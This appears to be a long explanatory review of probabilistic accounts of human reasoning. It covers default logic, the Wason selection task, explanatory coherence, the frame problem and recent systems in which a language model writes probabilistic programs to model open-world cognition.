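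In real beliefs, small risks of error add up. If someone is 99% sure of each of 100 independent things, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%. John's belief about the cereal carried an ordinary risk of error, larger than the risk that a given lottery ticket wins. Infinitesimals make such beliefs consistent by treating ordinary risks as vanishingly small, and people notice the difference in the lottery case. The method also cannot combine moderate evidence. Several fairly reliable witnesses should together be convincing, but in terms of surprise each counts for nothing. McCarthy acknowledged the same limit in circumscription, which suits snap decisions rather than weighing evidence.

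The default rules also leave open whether yellow birds fly, because yellow birds might all be among the surprising exceptions. Pearl suggested in 1990 that the reasoner should treat every situation as no more surprising than the rules require, which is close to McCarthy's idea of minimising abnormality. Under this assumption yellow birds fly, but other defaults about birds, such as having feathers, no longer apply to penguins, because penguins are exceptional birds. McCarthy's approach handles penguins better because it labels each kind of abnormality separately.

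Pearl's proposal shows that someone can reason with defaults and still obey the rules of probability. The Tweety example alone therefore cannot show that common sense is not probabilistic, at least at the computational level. But Pearl's proposal does not show that people store degrees of surprise, since someone following Reiter's steps would draw the same conclusions about Tweety. The experiments on withdrawn inferences need harder cases to distinguish these possibilities.

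### Must a rational reasoner use probability?

Some defenders of probability think that mathematics settles the choice of formalism. They rely partly on Dutch book arguments, which show that anyone whose bets break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss, like Mary with her horse-race tickets.

A theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946 derives the usual rules of probability from requirements on any scale of plausibility, without mentioning betting. In Cheeseman's list of these requirements, a single real number must represent how plausible a statement is, the ends of the scale must agree with logic, and anything that makes a statement slightly more plausible must make its negation slightly less so. The order of the calculation must not affect the result, the reasoner should use all the available evidence where possible, and equivalent problems must get equal answers.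 Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, went further and claimed that probability could do anything its rivals could do, and do it better.

Someone who reasons with defaults can reject the first requirement. She can conclude that Tweety flies and that her meeting is on Wednesday without judging which is more plausible or assigning a number to either.

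In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013), Ernest Davis, who with Marcus criticised the models of poems and falling towers, accepts the requirements for the sake of argument but still finds that little about minds follows from the theorems. He does not dispute that probabilistic models are often useful, and he grants that someone whose judgments reliably break the rules is in that respect irrational. But the rules are very weak constraints. With six possible pieces of evidence, a reasoner has 64 conditional probabilities for a conclusion, one for each set of evidence she might have, and any values between 0 and 1 are consistent with the axioms.

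The theorems also guarantee only that some probabilistic model exists, and that model may be unusable. Harman worried that a model of k propositions can need 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers. Davis imagines a job test with ten questions and a pass mark of five, where 90% of those who pass get an offer and 90% of those who fail do not. The rule "whoever passes gets the job" predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. A Bayesian network with an arrow from each answer to the offer needs a table of 1,024 probabilities and perhaps a million examples to learn them. A probabilistic model can also include the simple rule with a probability of 90%, but this adds almost nothing to the rule.

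The theorems also don't help anyone choose between models. Suppose that people who know little about the Catholic Church see photographs of priests, all men, and judge how likely it is that all 400,000 priests are men. Davis gives them a prior of 10% that all are men, 10% that none are, and the rest spread evenly over the proportions between. After 11 photographs, they should be 60% confident that all priests are men. Another prior treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss, so the photographs are no evidence about the other priests. This prior would be absurd for priests but sensible for the babies born in Brazil last year. Both models obey every axiom. Davis thinks that someone who used the wrong model would be more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than someone who made the mistake about Linda.

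Davis also doubts that people have a stable prior for most propositions. Participants in an experiment will give a number if asked, but the number may come from the procedure, and another procedure may produce a different one.

Even very strange answers can satisfy the theorems. Davis imagines someone who gives a 10% probability to all priests being men, raises it to 90% after seeing one or two photographs, and returns to 10% after three. These beliefs would be coherent if she thought the experimenter would almost certainly show exactly two photographs if all priests were men, and none otherwise.

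## If-then reasoning and the choice between explanations

Theorems about rational belief do not show how people actually reason, but researchers can compare probabilistic models with rival models on the same data. Much of this work is about conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q". A smaller part is about how people choose between competing explanations.

### The selection task

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, a person sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person has to say which cards she must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Logically, she should turn over the A and the 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the rule. In four early experiments, only 4% of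 participants made this choice, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose A alone.

These results led many psychologists to doubt human rationality. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, replied that logic was the wrong standard. *From is to ought, and back* explains that, on the traditional reading, the rule concerns only the four cards and is true unless one of them breaks it. Oaksford and Chater read it instead as a claim about the probability of an even number given a vowel. A person then has two hypotheses, that vowels always go with even numbers and that letters and numbers are unrelated. She picks the cards she expects to learn the most from.

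Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. Suppose that 10% of people have eaten tripe, that 10% of the others feel sick anyway, and that the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. An investigator considers asking a tripe eater how she feels.

1. If the hypothesis is true, the tripe eater certainly feels sick. If tripe and sickness are unrelated, she feels sick with probability 10%. The overall probability that she feels sick is therefore 55%.
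2. If she does, belief in the hypothesis rises to 91%. If she feels well, the hypothesis is false.
3. Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when belief is at 50%, 0.44 bits at 91%, and 0 when the answer is certain. After the question, the investigator can expect 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.76.

The table gives the result for all four cards. It also shows how often people chose each card, using data that Oaksford and Chater pooled from 34 tests of the task with 845 participants in total. The figures in the last column are for a case where half of all people have eaten tripe and half of the others feel sick.

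| Card | Person in the example | People choosing the card | Expected gain, rare | Expected gain, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has eaten tripe | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Feels sick | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Feels well | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | Has not eaten tripe | 16% | 0 | 0 |

When tripe eating and sickness are both rare, the cards rank in the same order by information gain as by how often people choose them. Asking someone who feels well whether she ate tripe tells you little, because she almost certainly didn't. Asking someone who feels sick is more informative, because if she did eat tripe, that would be a striking coincidence unless the two were connected. When tripe eating and sickness are both common, the most informative cards are A and 7, the logically correct choice.

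The account therefore depends on people treating vowels and even numbers as rare, although half of all numbers are even. Oaksford and Chater argue that everyday rules are mostly about categories such as cars or gorillas, which cover very few things, and that people bring this expectation to the cards. The assumption is then reasonable in general but false for this rule, so the model explains the choices as a sensible habit, not as the best answer to this particular task.

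### Changing how common things are

If people assume by habit that the properties are rare, clear evidence that they are common should change their choices. In a 1997 study by Oaksford, Chater and colleagues, people tested a rule by choosing only between cards like the 2 and cards like the 7. The sizes of the stacks showed how common each kind was. As cards like the 2 became more common, people chose fewer of them and more cards like the 7. The effect remained when people chose from stacks of equal size, so they were not simply picking from the smaller stack.

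Klaus Oberauer and colleagues found no such effect in two of their three experiments in 1999. They told participants the proportions in a pack of 1,000 cards, drew a smaller sample at random, and drew the four cards from that sample. In 2003 Oaksford and Wakefield reused the materials from one of these experiments but showed people 40 cards, one at a time, before the task. Choices shifted as the model predicts. People seem to respond more readily to frequencies they have experienced than to frequencies they have read about.

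The way the model is fitted to these data still has a weakness, because *Optimal data selection*, by Oaksford and Chater, estimates the probabilities from the choices themselves. Oberauer and colleagues had instead used the probabilities they gave participants, and the model fitted poorly. Oaksford and Chater reply that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, and the estimates from Oberauer's first experiment were at least higher where they should have been (0.44 against 0.28 on average). Oaksford and Wakefield's method is better because they also asked participants to sort 50 imaginary cards into the four possible types, which measures the probabilities separately from the choices.

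### Inferences that people withdraw

Reading "if p, then q" as a high conditional probability also suggests an explanation of the suppression task, which Ruth Byrne reported in 1989. Participants read "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write", and said what followed from them. Some also read a second conditional, which named either a further requirement ("If the library stays open, she will study late in the library") or another reason to study ("If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library").

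The table gives the percentage of people who drew each inference, followed by a probability that I calculated from invented numbers. I assumed that the student has an essay on 40% of evenings, and studies late on 95% of those evenings and on 20% of the others. The further requirement reminds people that the library may be shut, which lowers the 95% to 60%. The other reason raises the 20% to 60%.

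| Inference | One conditional | Further requirement added | Other reason added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, so she studies late | 96% (0.95) | 38% (0.60) | 96% (0.95) |
| Not studying late, so no essay | 92% (0.96) | 33% (0.75) | 96% (0.92) |
| Studying late, so an essay | 71% (0.76) | 54% (0.67) | 13% (0.51) |
| No essay, so not studying late | 46% (0.80) | 63% (0.80) | 4% (0.40) |

The inferences in the top two rows are valid in classical logic, yet most people stopped drawing them after reading about the library's opening hours. Default logic allows this by treating a closed library as an exception. The probabilities allow it too, and they also explain why mentioning another reason to study weakens only the bottom two inferences, which are invalid in classical logic.

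The calculated probabilities mostly move in the right direction, but people's answers changed far more. One reason may be that participants had to choose a conclusion instead of giving a number. If they drew an inference only when it seemed probable enough, a moderate fall in probability could change most people's answers. Such a threshold is another choice rule, and Byrne's data do not show whether people follow it.

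### Possibilities instead of probabilities

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models explains both tasks differently. It holds that people reason by imagining the possibilities a sentence allows, and usually imagine only some of them. After reading the card rule, a person first imagines a vowel with an even number. She chooses the A if she reads the rule in one direction only, and the A and the 2 if she thinks it also works in reverse. She thinks of the 7 only if she also considers what would make the rule false.

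The suppression task can be explained without degrees of belief. People who read about the opening hours combine the two conditionals into one, "if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late". They then know only that, if she has an essay, either the library is open and she studies late, or it is closed and she does not. Reading about the textbooks brings to mind a possibility in which she studies late without an essay, which is a counterexample to the inference in the third row.

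In a 2015 review, Johnson-Laird, Sangeet Khemlani and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that the theory of mental models solves a problem that probability does not. Logic and probability both permit endless pointless conclusions, such as "it is raining and it is raining", which nobody draws. They did not reject probability altogether. In their theory, people can use mental models to reason about probabilities, and the process that builds the models is partly random.

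Oaksford and Chater compared the two theories on the 34 card tests, giving each theory two adjustable numbers per test. Mental model theory predicts that everyone will choose the A card, but 11% of people did not. When Oaksford and Chater set the predicted rate close to 100%, the theory failed in 33 of the 34 tests. When they set it to the observed 89%, the theory failed in only one test, the same number as their own theory, but its total misfit was still larger (111 against 88, where 0 is a perfect fit). That difference is not large, and the comparison covers only how often people chose each card, not which cards they chose together.

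Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, analyzed the combinations of cards people chose in 228 experiments. If people decided about each card separately, their choices in an experiment should be as varied as those of a computer that picks each card at random at the observed rate. In one experiment with 351 participants, the choices were less varied than in any of 10,000 such simulations, so people were choosing cards as sets. Ragni and colleagues set Oaksford and Chater's model aside because it predicts only whether pairs of cards tend to go together, not how often people will choose each set. An updated version of Johnson-Laird and Wason's 1970 theory does predict these frequencies.

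David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer objected that pooled data cannot show how an individual chooses. If half the participants thought the properties were rare and half did not, the pooled choices would form clusters even if each person decided about the cards one by one. The clusters therefore refute a model in which everyone has the same probabilities, but not a probabilistic model in which people's probabilities differ.

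The information account has more trouble with rules about permission, such as "If a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19". Nobody doubts this rule, so there is no hypothesis to learn about. The cards that could reveal a violation are the drinker and the person under age. Across 80 experiments with rules about what people may or must do, Ragni and colleagues found that 64% of those who made one of the four common choices picked the two cards that could reveal a violation, compared with 19% for abstract rules, such as those about letters and numbers. According to the model theory, the under-age drinker is an easy counterexample to imagine. A probabilistic model can explain the choice only by adding a value for catching offenders.

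Yet in 1997 Green and Over asked people how many of 100 patients in each of four groups they would examine to test a claim about a disease and a fever. About 70% wanted some from every group, with more from the groups that had the disease or the fever. Choosing among four fixed sets of cards cannot produce such graded answers. Hahn credits Oaksford and Chater with changing the standard of the debate. Before 1994 the psychology of reasoning was largely a list of effects, but afterwards their rivals also had to predict numbers.

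### Fuses, fevers and plants

Neither task shows whether people represent a conditional as part of a causal network. Hall, Ali and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, using pairs of conditionals with the same logical form but different causal structures. In "If the fuse blows, the lights go out" and "If there is a power cut, the lights go out", two causes share an effect. In "If someone has a fever, they have chickenpox" and "If someone has spots, they have chickenpox", two symptoms share a cause. Forty students learned that one cause or symptom was present and said whether this made the other more, less or equally likely.

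The "equal possibilities" column shows what mental model theory predicts if people treat every possibility as equally probable. In the power cut example, a full list has five possibilities. The fuse has blown in two of the five, and in one of the two that include a power cut, so learning of a power cut should raise the probability of a blown fuse from 40% to 50%.

| What students knew | Causal network | Equal possibilities | Students' average answer |
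|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, lights out | Fuse less likely | No change | Less likely |
| Power cut, lights unknown | No change | Fuse more likely | Less likely |
| Spots, chickenpox known | No change | No change | Fever more likely |
| Spots, chickenpox unknown | Fever more likely | Fever more likely | More likely |

Only the network predicts different answers for causes and symptoms, and this difference was by far the largest effect. The students also showed explaining away in the first row. But they gave much the same answers whether or not they knew about the lights or the chickenpox, so the second and third rows show Markov violations like those in the experiments on causal systems.

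Hall and colleagues saw that a simpler account, "shallow encoding", could explain all four rows. On this account, people drop the shared effect or cause and remember only "a fuse or a power cut, but not both" and "fever and spots together". To test this, they gave 28 other students causes that work only jointly, such as "If the plant is watered often, it will grow" and "If the plant receives light, it will grow". Someone who had stored "water and light together" should infer light from water as readily as fever from spots. In a network where both causes are necessary, learning that the plant was watered makes light slightly more probable if the plant is known to have grown, and no more probable if nobody knows whether it grew.

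The results matched the network's predictions. There was a small rise when the plant grew and no reliable change otherwise, both far below the rise for fever and spots. This is strong evidence against shallow encoding. The support for the network is weaker, because the small rise was only just statistically significant and knowing whether the plant grew did not improve the overall fit.

Johnson-Laird's theory does allow people to give possibilities unequal probabilities when they have reason to. Hall and colleagues answer that a list of possibilities with freely chosen probabilities is just a joint distribution and, unlike an arrow diagram, does not explain why people choose the particular numbers that make two causes independent. They also criticise a revised version of the theory, in which "p" no longer implies "p or q". If people are told that the lights will go out if a fuse blows or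 the power is cut, and that a fuse has blown, they readily conclude that the lights will go out. This seems to require inferring "a fuse has blown or the power is cut" from "a fuse has blown", which the revision forbids.

### Explanatory coherence

People may choose between explanations by judging how well the parts of each story fit together. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard turned this idea into a program called ECHO. Each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A hypothesis and the evidence it explains support each other, and hypotheses that contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence inhibit each other. Evidence also gets a little support of its own because someone observed it. The links between units have no direction, unlike the arrows in a Bayesian network.

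Suppose a woman is in a coma. The hypothesis that her husband poisoned her explains three facts, while the hypothesis that she took an overdose explains only one of them. Each supporting link has a strength of 0.04, the inhibiting link has a strength of 0.06, and each fact receives 0.05 for having been observed.

1. Every unit starts close to zero.
2. On each round, a unit loses 5% of its activation and moves up or down according to its neighbours' activations multiplied by the strengths of the links.
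3. The facts become active first and pass support to the hypotheses. Poisoning gets more, so it begins to push the overdose down.
4. The network settles with poisoning at 0.63 and the overdose at −0.23.

The figure of 0.63 means that the program accepts the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis has a 63% chance of being true, because these figures are not probabilities.

In a 2004 comparison, Thagard applied both a coherence network and a Bayesian network to the trials of Claus von Bülow. In 1982 a jury in Rhode Island convicted von Bülow of trying to kill his wealthy wife with insulin, and in 1985, after a successful appeal, a second jury acquitted him. Thagard found that both networks could represent the case but preferred coherence as an account of how jurors think. A Bayesian network needs many conditional probabilities, such as the chance of finding insulin on a needle if the husband was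 innocent. Jurors have no obvious source for these numbers, but they can easily say which hypothesis explains which fact.

The von Bülow case cannot show which account is right about jurors, since a modeller who already knows the verdict can build either network to reach it. ECHO's lack of probabilities is also a drawback. A positive mammogram could be due to cancer or to a false alarm. If both hypotheses are linked to the result with equal strength, they come out equally acceptable, although 89 of the 98 women with a positive result in Gigerenzer's example are healthy. A modeller can strengthen the link to the false alarm, but to do so she needs to know how common false alarms are, which is the kind of number ECHO was supposed to avoid.

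Finding the most coherent set of beliefs is also NP-hard, as Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt showed in 1998. ECHO settles quickly because it does not guarantee the best answer, and Bayesians can defend approximate inference in the same way.

### Legal arguments from small networks

In 2013, Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and David Lagnado answered the complaint about unmanageable networks. They argued that people can build a Bayesian network for a legal case from a few small, reusable patterns, which they called idioms. One idiom links a hypothesis and the reliability of a source to what the source reports, as in the example of Ann, Ben and the witness. Others cover motive and opportunity, alternative causes of the same evidence, and alibis.

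The alibi idiom adds an arrow from guilt to the witness's reliability, because some witnesses have a reason to lie only if the defendant is guilty. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and then his mother says he was at home with her. She would say this with probability 90% if he was innocent and 60% if he was guilty, so the probability of guilt falls only to 40%. A stranger might give the same alibi with probability 90% if he was innocent but only 10% if he was guilty, and then the probability of guilt would fall to 10%. If a camera later shows that the mother lied, her lie is also evidence of guilt.

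This method makes it easier to decide which probabilities matter, but someone still has to supply them. Fenton, Neil and Lagnado offer it as a way to make legal arguments explicit and checkable, which does not require jurors to have such networks in their heads. As a claim about how people think, the idea fits Pearl and Russell's suggestion that people assemble small networks when they need them. It would be easier to test than the claim that people use a single network for a whole trial, because an experimenter can vary one witness's reasons to lie and check whether people's beliefs change as the idiom requires.

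### Does a good explanation earn extra belief?

Bayesians can agree that explanations matter, since a hypothesis that explains the evidence well usually makes that evidence probable. The dispute is whether explanatory quality should, or does, add anything beyond the prior and the likelihood. In 2015, Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach tested whether it does in practice.

In one of their experiments, a coin toss decided between two urns, one with 30 black and 10 white balls and the other with 15 black and 25 white. People watched a series of draws from the chosen urn, and after each draw they rated how well each urn explained the balls so far and how probable each urn was. After one black ball, Bayes' rule gives the first urn a probability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.375), or 67%. Someone who gives the better explanation a small bonus, say by adding 0.1 to the product of its prior and likelihood before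 rescaling, would say 72%.

Across three experiments, statistical models that included people's ratings of the explanations predicted the probabilities they gave better than models that used only the Bayesian answer. The ratings therefore helped predict how people's beliefs departed from strict conditionalization. This departure may be reasonable. In Douven's 2013 computer simulations, learners who gave a bonus to the best explanation tended to become confident of the true hypothesis sooner than Bayesian learners, although their beliefs were less accurate on average.

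However, because the same people gave both ratings, the result does not establish that explanation changed their beliefs. Someone who misremembered the urns or gave too much weight to the latest ball would make the same error in both ratings, and one rating would then predict the other. A cleaner test would be to give people two hypotheses with equal priors and likelihoods, one describing a mechanism and the other only stating a correlation. Bayes' rule requires equal belief in the two, so a consistent preference for the mechanism could not come from the priors or likelihoods.

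## Deciding which facts matter

In the experiments on explanation, someone had already listed the possibilities, such as which of two urns a ball came from or whether the husband did it. A Bayesian network likewise includes only the variables that someone has put into it. The researcher chooses these in a laboratory, but elsewhere people choose them for themselves, usually without noticing, and it is not obvious that probability theory can explain how.

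### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version of this problem in 1969. A logical description of an action has to state both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Painting a block, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program might need up to 100,000 such statements, nearly all of them about facts that stay the same. Logicians later found compact ways to state this. Bayesian networks also handle it well, because an intervention replaces one variable's probability table and leaves the rest as they were.

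Philosophers use "frame problem" more broadly, for the question of how a mind works out which of its beliefs matter without going through them all. In a story that Daniel Dennett published in 1984, a robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The next robot checks the consequences of its actions, and is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, saves no time because it has to examine thousands of them in order to dismiss them.

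In 1983 Jerry Fodor turned this into an argument about the mind as a whole by contrasting perception with the forming of beliefs. Perception draws on limited information. Two equal lines, one ending in arrowheads and the other in tails, look unequal even to someone who has measured them. But any belief can bear on any other. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," Fodor wrote, and sometimes it does in practice. The rings of old cedar trees, for example, record a burst of cosmic radiation in 774 and 775.

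Fodor developed the argument in a book published in 2000. Cognitive scientists usually understood computation as responding to the form of a symbol and its parts. But how much a belief matters depends on what else a person believes and intends. News that there will be no wind tomorrow matters to someone who plans to sail to Chicago but not to someone who plans to drive, though the sentence has the same form for both. So a mind would have to consult everything it knows, which takes too long, or consult a small part, which it can choose only if it already knows what is relevant.

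Pearl's networks address this problem only for variables already in the graph, where missing arrows record what is irrelevant to what. And if almost anything can bear on almost anything else, few arrows are safe to leave out. A network of everything a person knows would then be dense, which would bring back Harman's explosion of combinations and make exact inference impractically slow.

### Small worlds and large ones

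The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* became a basis of Bayesian decision theory, saw a limit of this kind in the theory itself. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away.

Suppose that a six-egg omelette is worth 6, a five-egg omelette 5 and no omelette 0, and that washing the saucer costs 0.5. If the egg is rotten with probability p, the options are worth

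bowl: 6 × (1 − p)

saucer: 5.5 − p

throwing it away: 5

The bowl is best when p is below 10%, the saucer when p is between 10% and 50%, and throwing the egg away when p is higher. The calculation is this simple because the problem is a small world, with a fixed list of possible facts, actions and results. The list leaves out, for example, whether a guest is allergic to eggs.

Savage compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first would require a person to consider every possibility and choose a plan for a whole life in advance. Savage thought this ridiculous, and beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. Bayesian method therefore applies to small worlds that someone has cut out of the large one. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was probably a matter of judgment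 and experience.

### Assembling a network when it is needed

If a person uses only small worlds, the mind needs a way to build them. Pearl and Russell suggest that it assembles small networks when problems arise. In the 1997 encyclopedia entry, Pearl says the mind draws on a "mental library" of specialised neural networks, such as one for experience of seasons and rain and another for the properties of wet pavements. Pearl's example of such a problem is whether a running sprinkler could explain why someone slipped in the middle of a dry season.

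The pieces fit together because they share variables. The piece about seasons gives the probabilities of rain and of a running sprinkler in dry months, and the piece about pavements starts from those probabilities. With the numbers used earlier for the dry half of the year, learning that the pavement was slippery raises the probability that the sprinkler was running from 55% to 84%.

The 84% answer depends on which pieces the mind retrieves from the library. If a lorry had spilled oil on the street that morning, a mind that retrieved only the pieces about rain, sprinklers and wet pavements would blame the sprinkler just as confidently. Pearl does not explain how the mind finds the right pieces.

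### What a program can express

The pieces also need a format that can describe cases nobody has met, and probabilistic programs, with their chance steps, can do this. Here is one with invented numbers for a tug-of-war contest:

strength(person) = 1 or 2, with equal probability

effort(person, match) = 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0.4

pull(team, match) = the sum of strength × effort over the team's members

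winner(match) = the team with the higher pull, or a coin toss if they are equal

The program picks each person's strength once and keeps it, but picks a new effort for every match. Suppose Val beats Sam. Val's strength is 2 in 67% of the runs in which Val wins, up from 50% of all runs. If we also learn that Sam was hardly trying, the figure falls to 53%, which is explaining away, as in a network.

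A network with five variables (two for strength, two for effort and one for the result) would give the same answers for this match. But a season with 20 people and 30 matches between teams of two would need a network with 170 variables. The same four lines are in effect instructions for building these networks, and they cover any number of people, teams and matches.

Psychologists had earlier proposed rules that generate networks much as a grammar generates sentences. As *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* explains, such rules handle varying numbers of people but not people who reason about each other. One of its examples, here with invented numbers, is about Zoe, who wants to run into Ali after work. Ali works either at City Hall or at the hospital, and Zoe thinks the two equally likely. He would go to the Tavern 80% of the time from City Hall but only 30% of the time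 from the hospital, and otherwise to the Cellar. If Zoe finds him at the Tavern, her belief that he works at City Hall rises to 73%, and her estimate of the chance that he will be at the Tavern tomorrow rises from 55% to 66%.

To predict where Zoe will go tomorrow, a program can run her inference about Ali inside its own inference. It can then add Ali's guess about Zoe's guess, and so on. A fixed network could instead include a table of what Zoe does after each possible observation, but someone would have to work out her reasoning beforehand and enter the results.

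This freedom lets people write programs that make no sense. A natural way to express Zoe's wish in a general probabilistic language is to favour runs in which she meets Ali. The program then predicts that they will almost certainly meet, as if Zoe knew where he was because she wanted to find him. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* describes memo, a specialised language that rejects such a program because it tracks what each person knows and chooses. Even in a sound language, someone still has to decide what to write.

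### A system that writes its own models

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) use a language model to decide which facts matter. Their design, which they call a model synthesis architecture, writes a small program for the problem at hand and uses it to calculate the answer. An ideal Bayesian would instead calculate the probability of an answer given the problem and everything she knows.

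Their prototype uses Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose it reads that Kay beat Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war contest but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited her from then on.

1. The language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code. One line requires that Kay beat Avery in match 1, and another that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1. The code uses terms such as "pulled muscle" that nothing has defined yet.
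2. The language model writes a description, in ordinary English, of what else matters. It may propose that stronger athletes tend to try harder, that few athletes pull a muscle in any given match, and that an injury weakens an athlete in later matches. It also lists the concepts and which depends on which, much like the graph of a Bayesian network without its probabilities.
3. It produces eight versions of this description. The same language model, with different instructions, scores them, and the system keeps the best.
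4. From the chosen description, the language model writes a probabilistic program. In one such program, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and afterwards pulls with 70% of her strength. The system accepts the first program that runs.
5. The system runs the program repeatedly, keeps the runs that match the story, and reads the answers off them.

Each pass stands for one person, who pictures the situation in one way. Wong and colleagues simulated ten people for each story and compared the simulated answers with those of real participants. Each story gave results in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon and came with eight questions. These asked how strong certain athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot, and who would win a new match. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, to show how uncertain they were.

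| Experiment | What participants read | Participants | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full account of how the sport works | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | A brief account that named the main factors | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | A brief account and a new fact that someone else had made up | 20 | 9 |

For the third experiment, Wong and colleagues asked another 20 people to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their own prediction. One wrote that an athlete had taken an energy drink, and another that an athlete had barely slept.

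In all three experiments, the system's average answers were generally about as close to people's as one random half of the participants was to the other, and so was the spread of its answers. In the first two experiments, it did roughly as well as programs the researchers had written by hand. The third had no such programs because nobody had known in advance that energy drinks would come up.

Llama on its own, answering either directly or after reasoning step by step, usually matched people less well than the full system did. The gap was widest in the third experiment, and wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although both sports work the same way in the stories. Psychologists had published similar tug-of-war problems for years, so Llama's training data may have included them. In the biathlon, Llama alone did about as well as the full system. Llama typically gave too much weight to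 one surprising result. If a pair of athletes usually beat a rival but lost once, it tended to conclude that the rival was stronger, while people and the synthesised programs treated the loss as a fluke.

The comparison was uneven, however, because for each story the full system saw worked examples from the other two sports, including programs, while Llama alone got only the participants' instructions and the story. The examples showed how strength and effort combine, which may account for some of the advantage. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. Wong and colleagues expect such models to answer better on their own and also to write better programs, but the experiment cannot show which improvement would matter more. The human answers were also noisy, especially in the third experiment, which had only 20 judges.

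Other work supports the general idea. *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (2020) describes an earlier system, a probabilistic program that called a language model. On two open-ended tasks, the system matched the range of people's answers better than language models alone. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, reports a study in which a language model turned descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into physics simulations like those for the falling towers. People read the same descriptions and judged which colour of block would fall if someone bumped the table. The simulations predicted their judgments almost as well as earlier simulations had predicted judgments about pictures.

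### Whether this answers Fodor

The architecture answers part of the argument. Llama's training has spread its knowledge over billions of numbers, and the whole context affects what it produces next. When a story mentions a pulled muscle, Llama produces relevant facts about injuries without searching through everything else. Fodor's dilemma assumed that a mechanism must either check every belief or know beforehand which to check, and a language model does neither. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had made a related point in 2006, that a mental system can be economical if it consults only a little information at a time, even if it could in principle consult anything.

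But a language model now finds what is relevant, and Bayes' rule is applied only afterwards. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel at her university, which is part of the University of California. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. A language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and gave each combination a value. Flying to Berkeley got 5, and flying to Irvine, a short drive from San Diego, got −2. The model then wrote a memo program to infer Travis's destination from his ticket.

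If the program's one adjustable number, which governs how closely choices follow values, is set to 1, the probability of Irvine is 0.06% and that of Berkeley is 27%. The arithmetic is Bayesian, but the language model had already selected distance as the fact that mattered, and its table of values had made flying to Irvine seem a very poor choice.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, but nobody has shown that it picks variables by weighing a prior against a likelihood. Wong and colleagues describe the choice as a search for the most useful model, and their prototype uses a language model's ratings to choose the best description. They never compare the result with what a reasoner who used all the background knowledge would conclude, and no such calculation is feasible. So an answer can be coherent within the program and still be wrong because the program left something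 out, as in Savage's small worlds.

Some researchers try to apply decision theory to this choice by asking which small model gives the best decisions for the least effort. In a 2022 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, people planning routes through mazes were most aware of the obstacles that such a calculation picks out. This is good evidence that people build useful, simplified models. But a researcher needs to know the whole maze to work out which obstacles a planner can ignore. Wong and colleagues note that work of this kind does little to explain how a mind arrives at the small model.

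Their own experiments also tested only part of the problem. In the third, the story mentioned the new fact, so the system had to work out how an energy drink affects a match but didn't have to think of energy drinks unprompted. They kept only nine of the 81 added details, choosing those about a single athlete and leaving out general ones such as rain. The system also struggled with injuries that affect later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events, much as modellers supply hypothesis spaces.

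Tenenbaum considers whether people's minds work like this to be one of the main open questions. Brain imaging offers a little support for the idea that language is separate from the reasoning that uses it. The brain's language network responds equally to stories about people's thoughts and stories about physical events, while another network responds strongly only to the stories about thoughts. This is consistent with a system that extracts information from words and passes it to specialised reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning takes the form of a program.

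A stricter test would leave the decisive fact unstated. A story could mention that a canoe race takes place in La Paz, where one team lives and the other has just arrived from the coast. The altitude, about 3,600 metres, should favour the local team, but readers would have to think of it themselves. Researchers could compare how often altitude appears in the synthesised programs with how often it affects people's predictions. If the two rates differed greatly, the language model would be a poor account of how people find relevant facts, however good the programs' inferences were.
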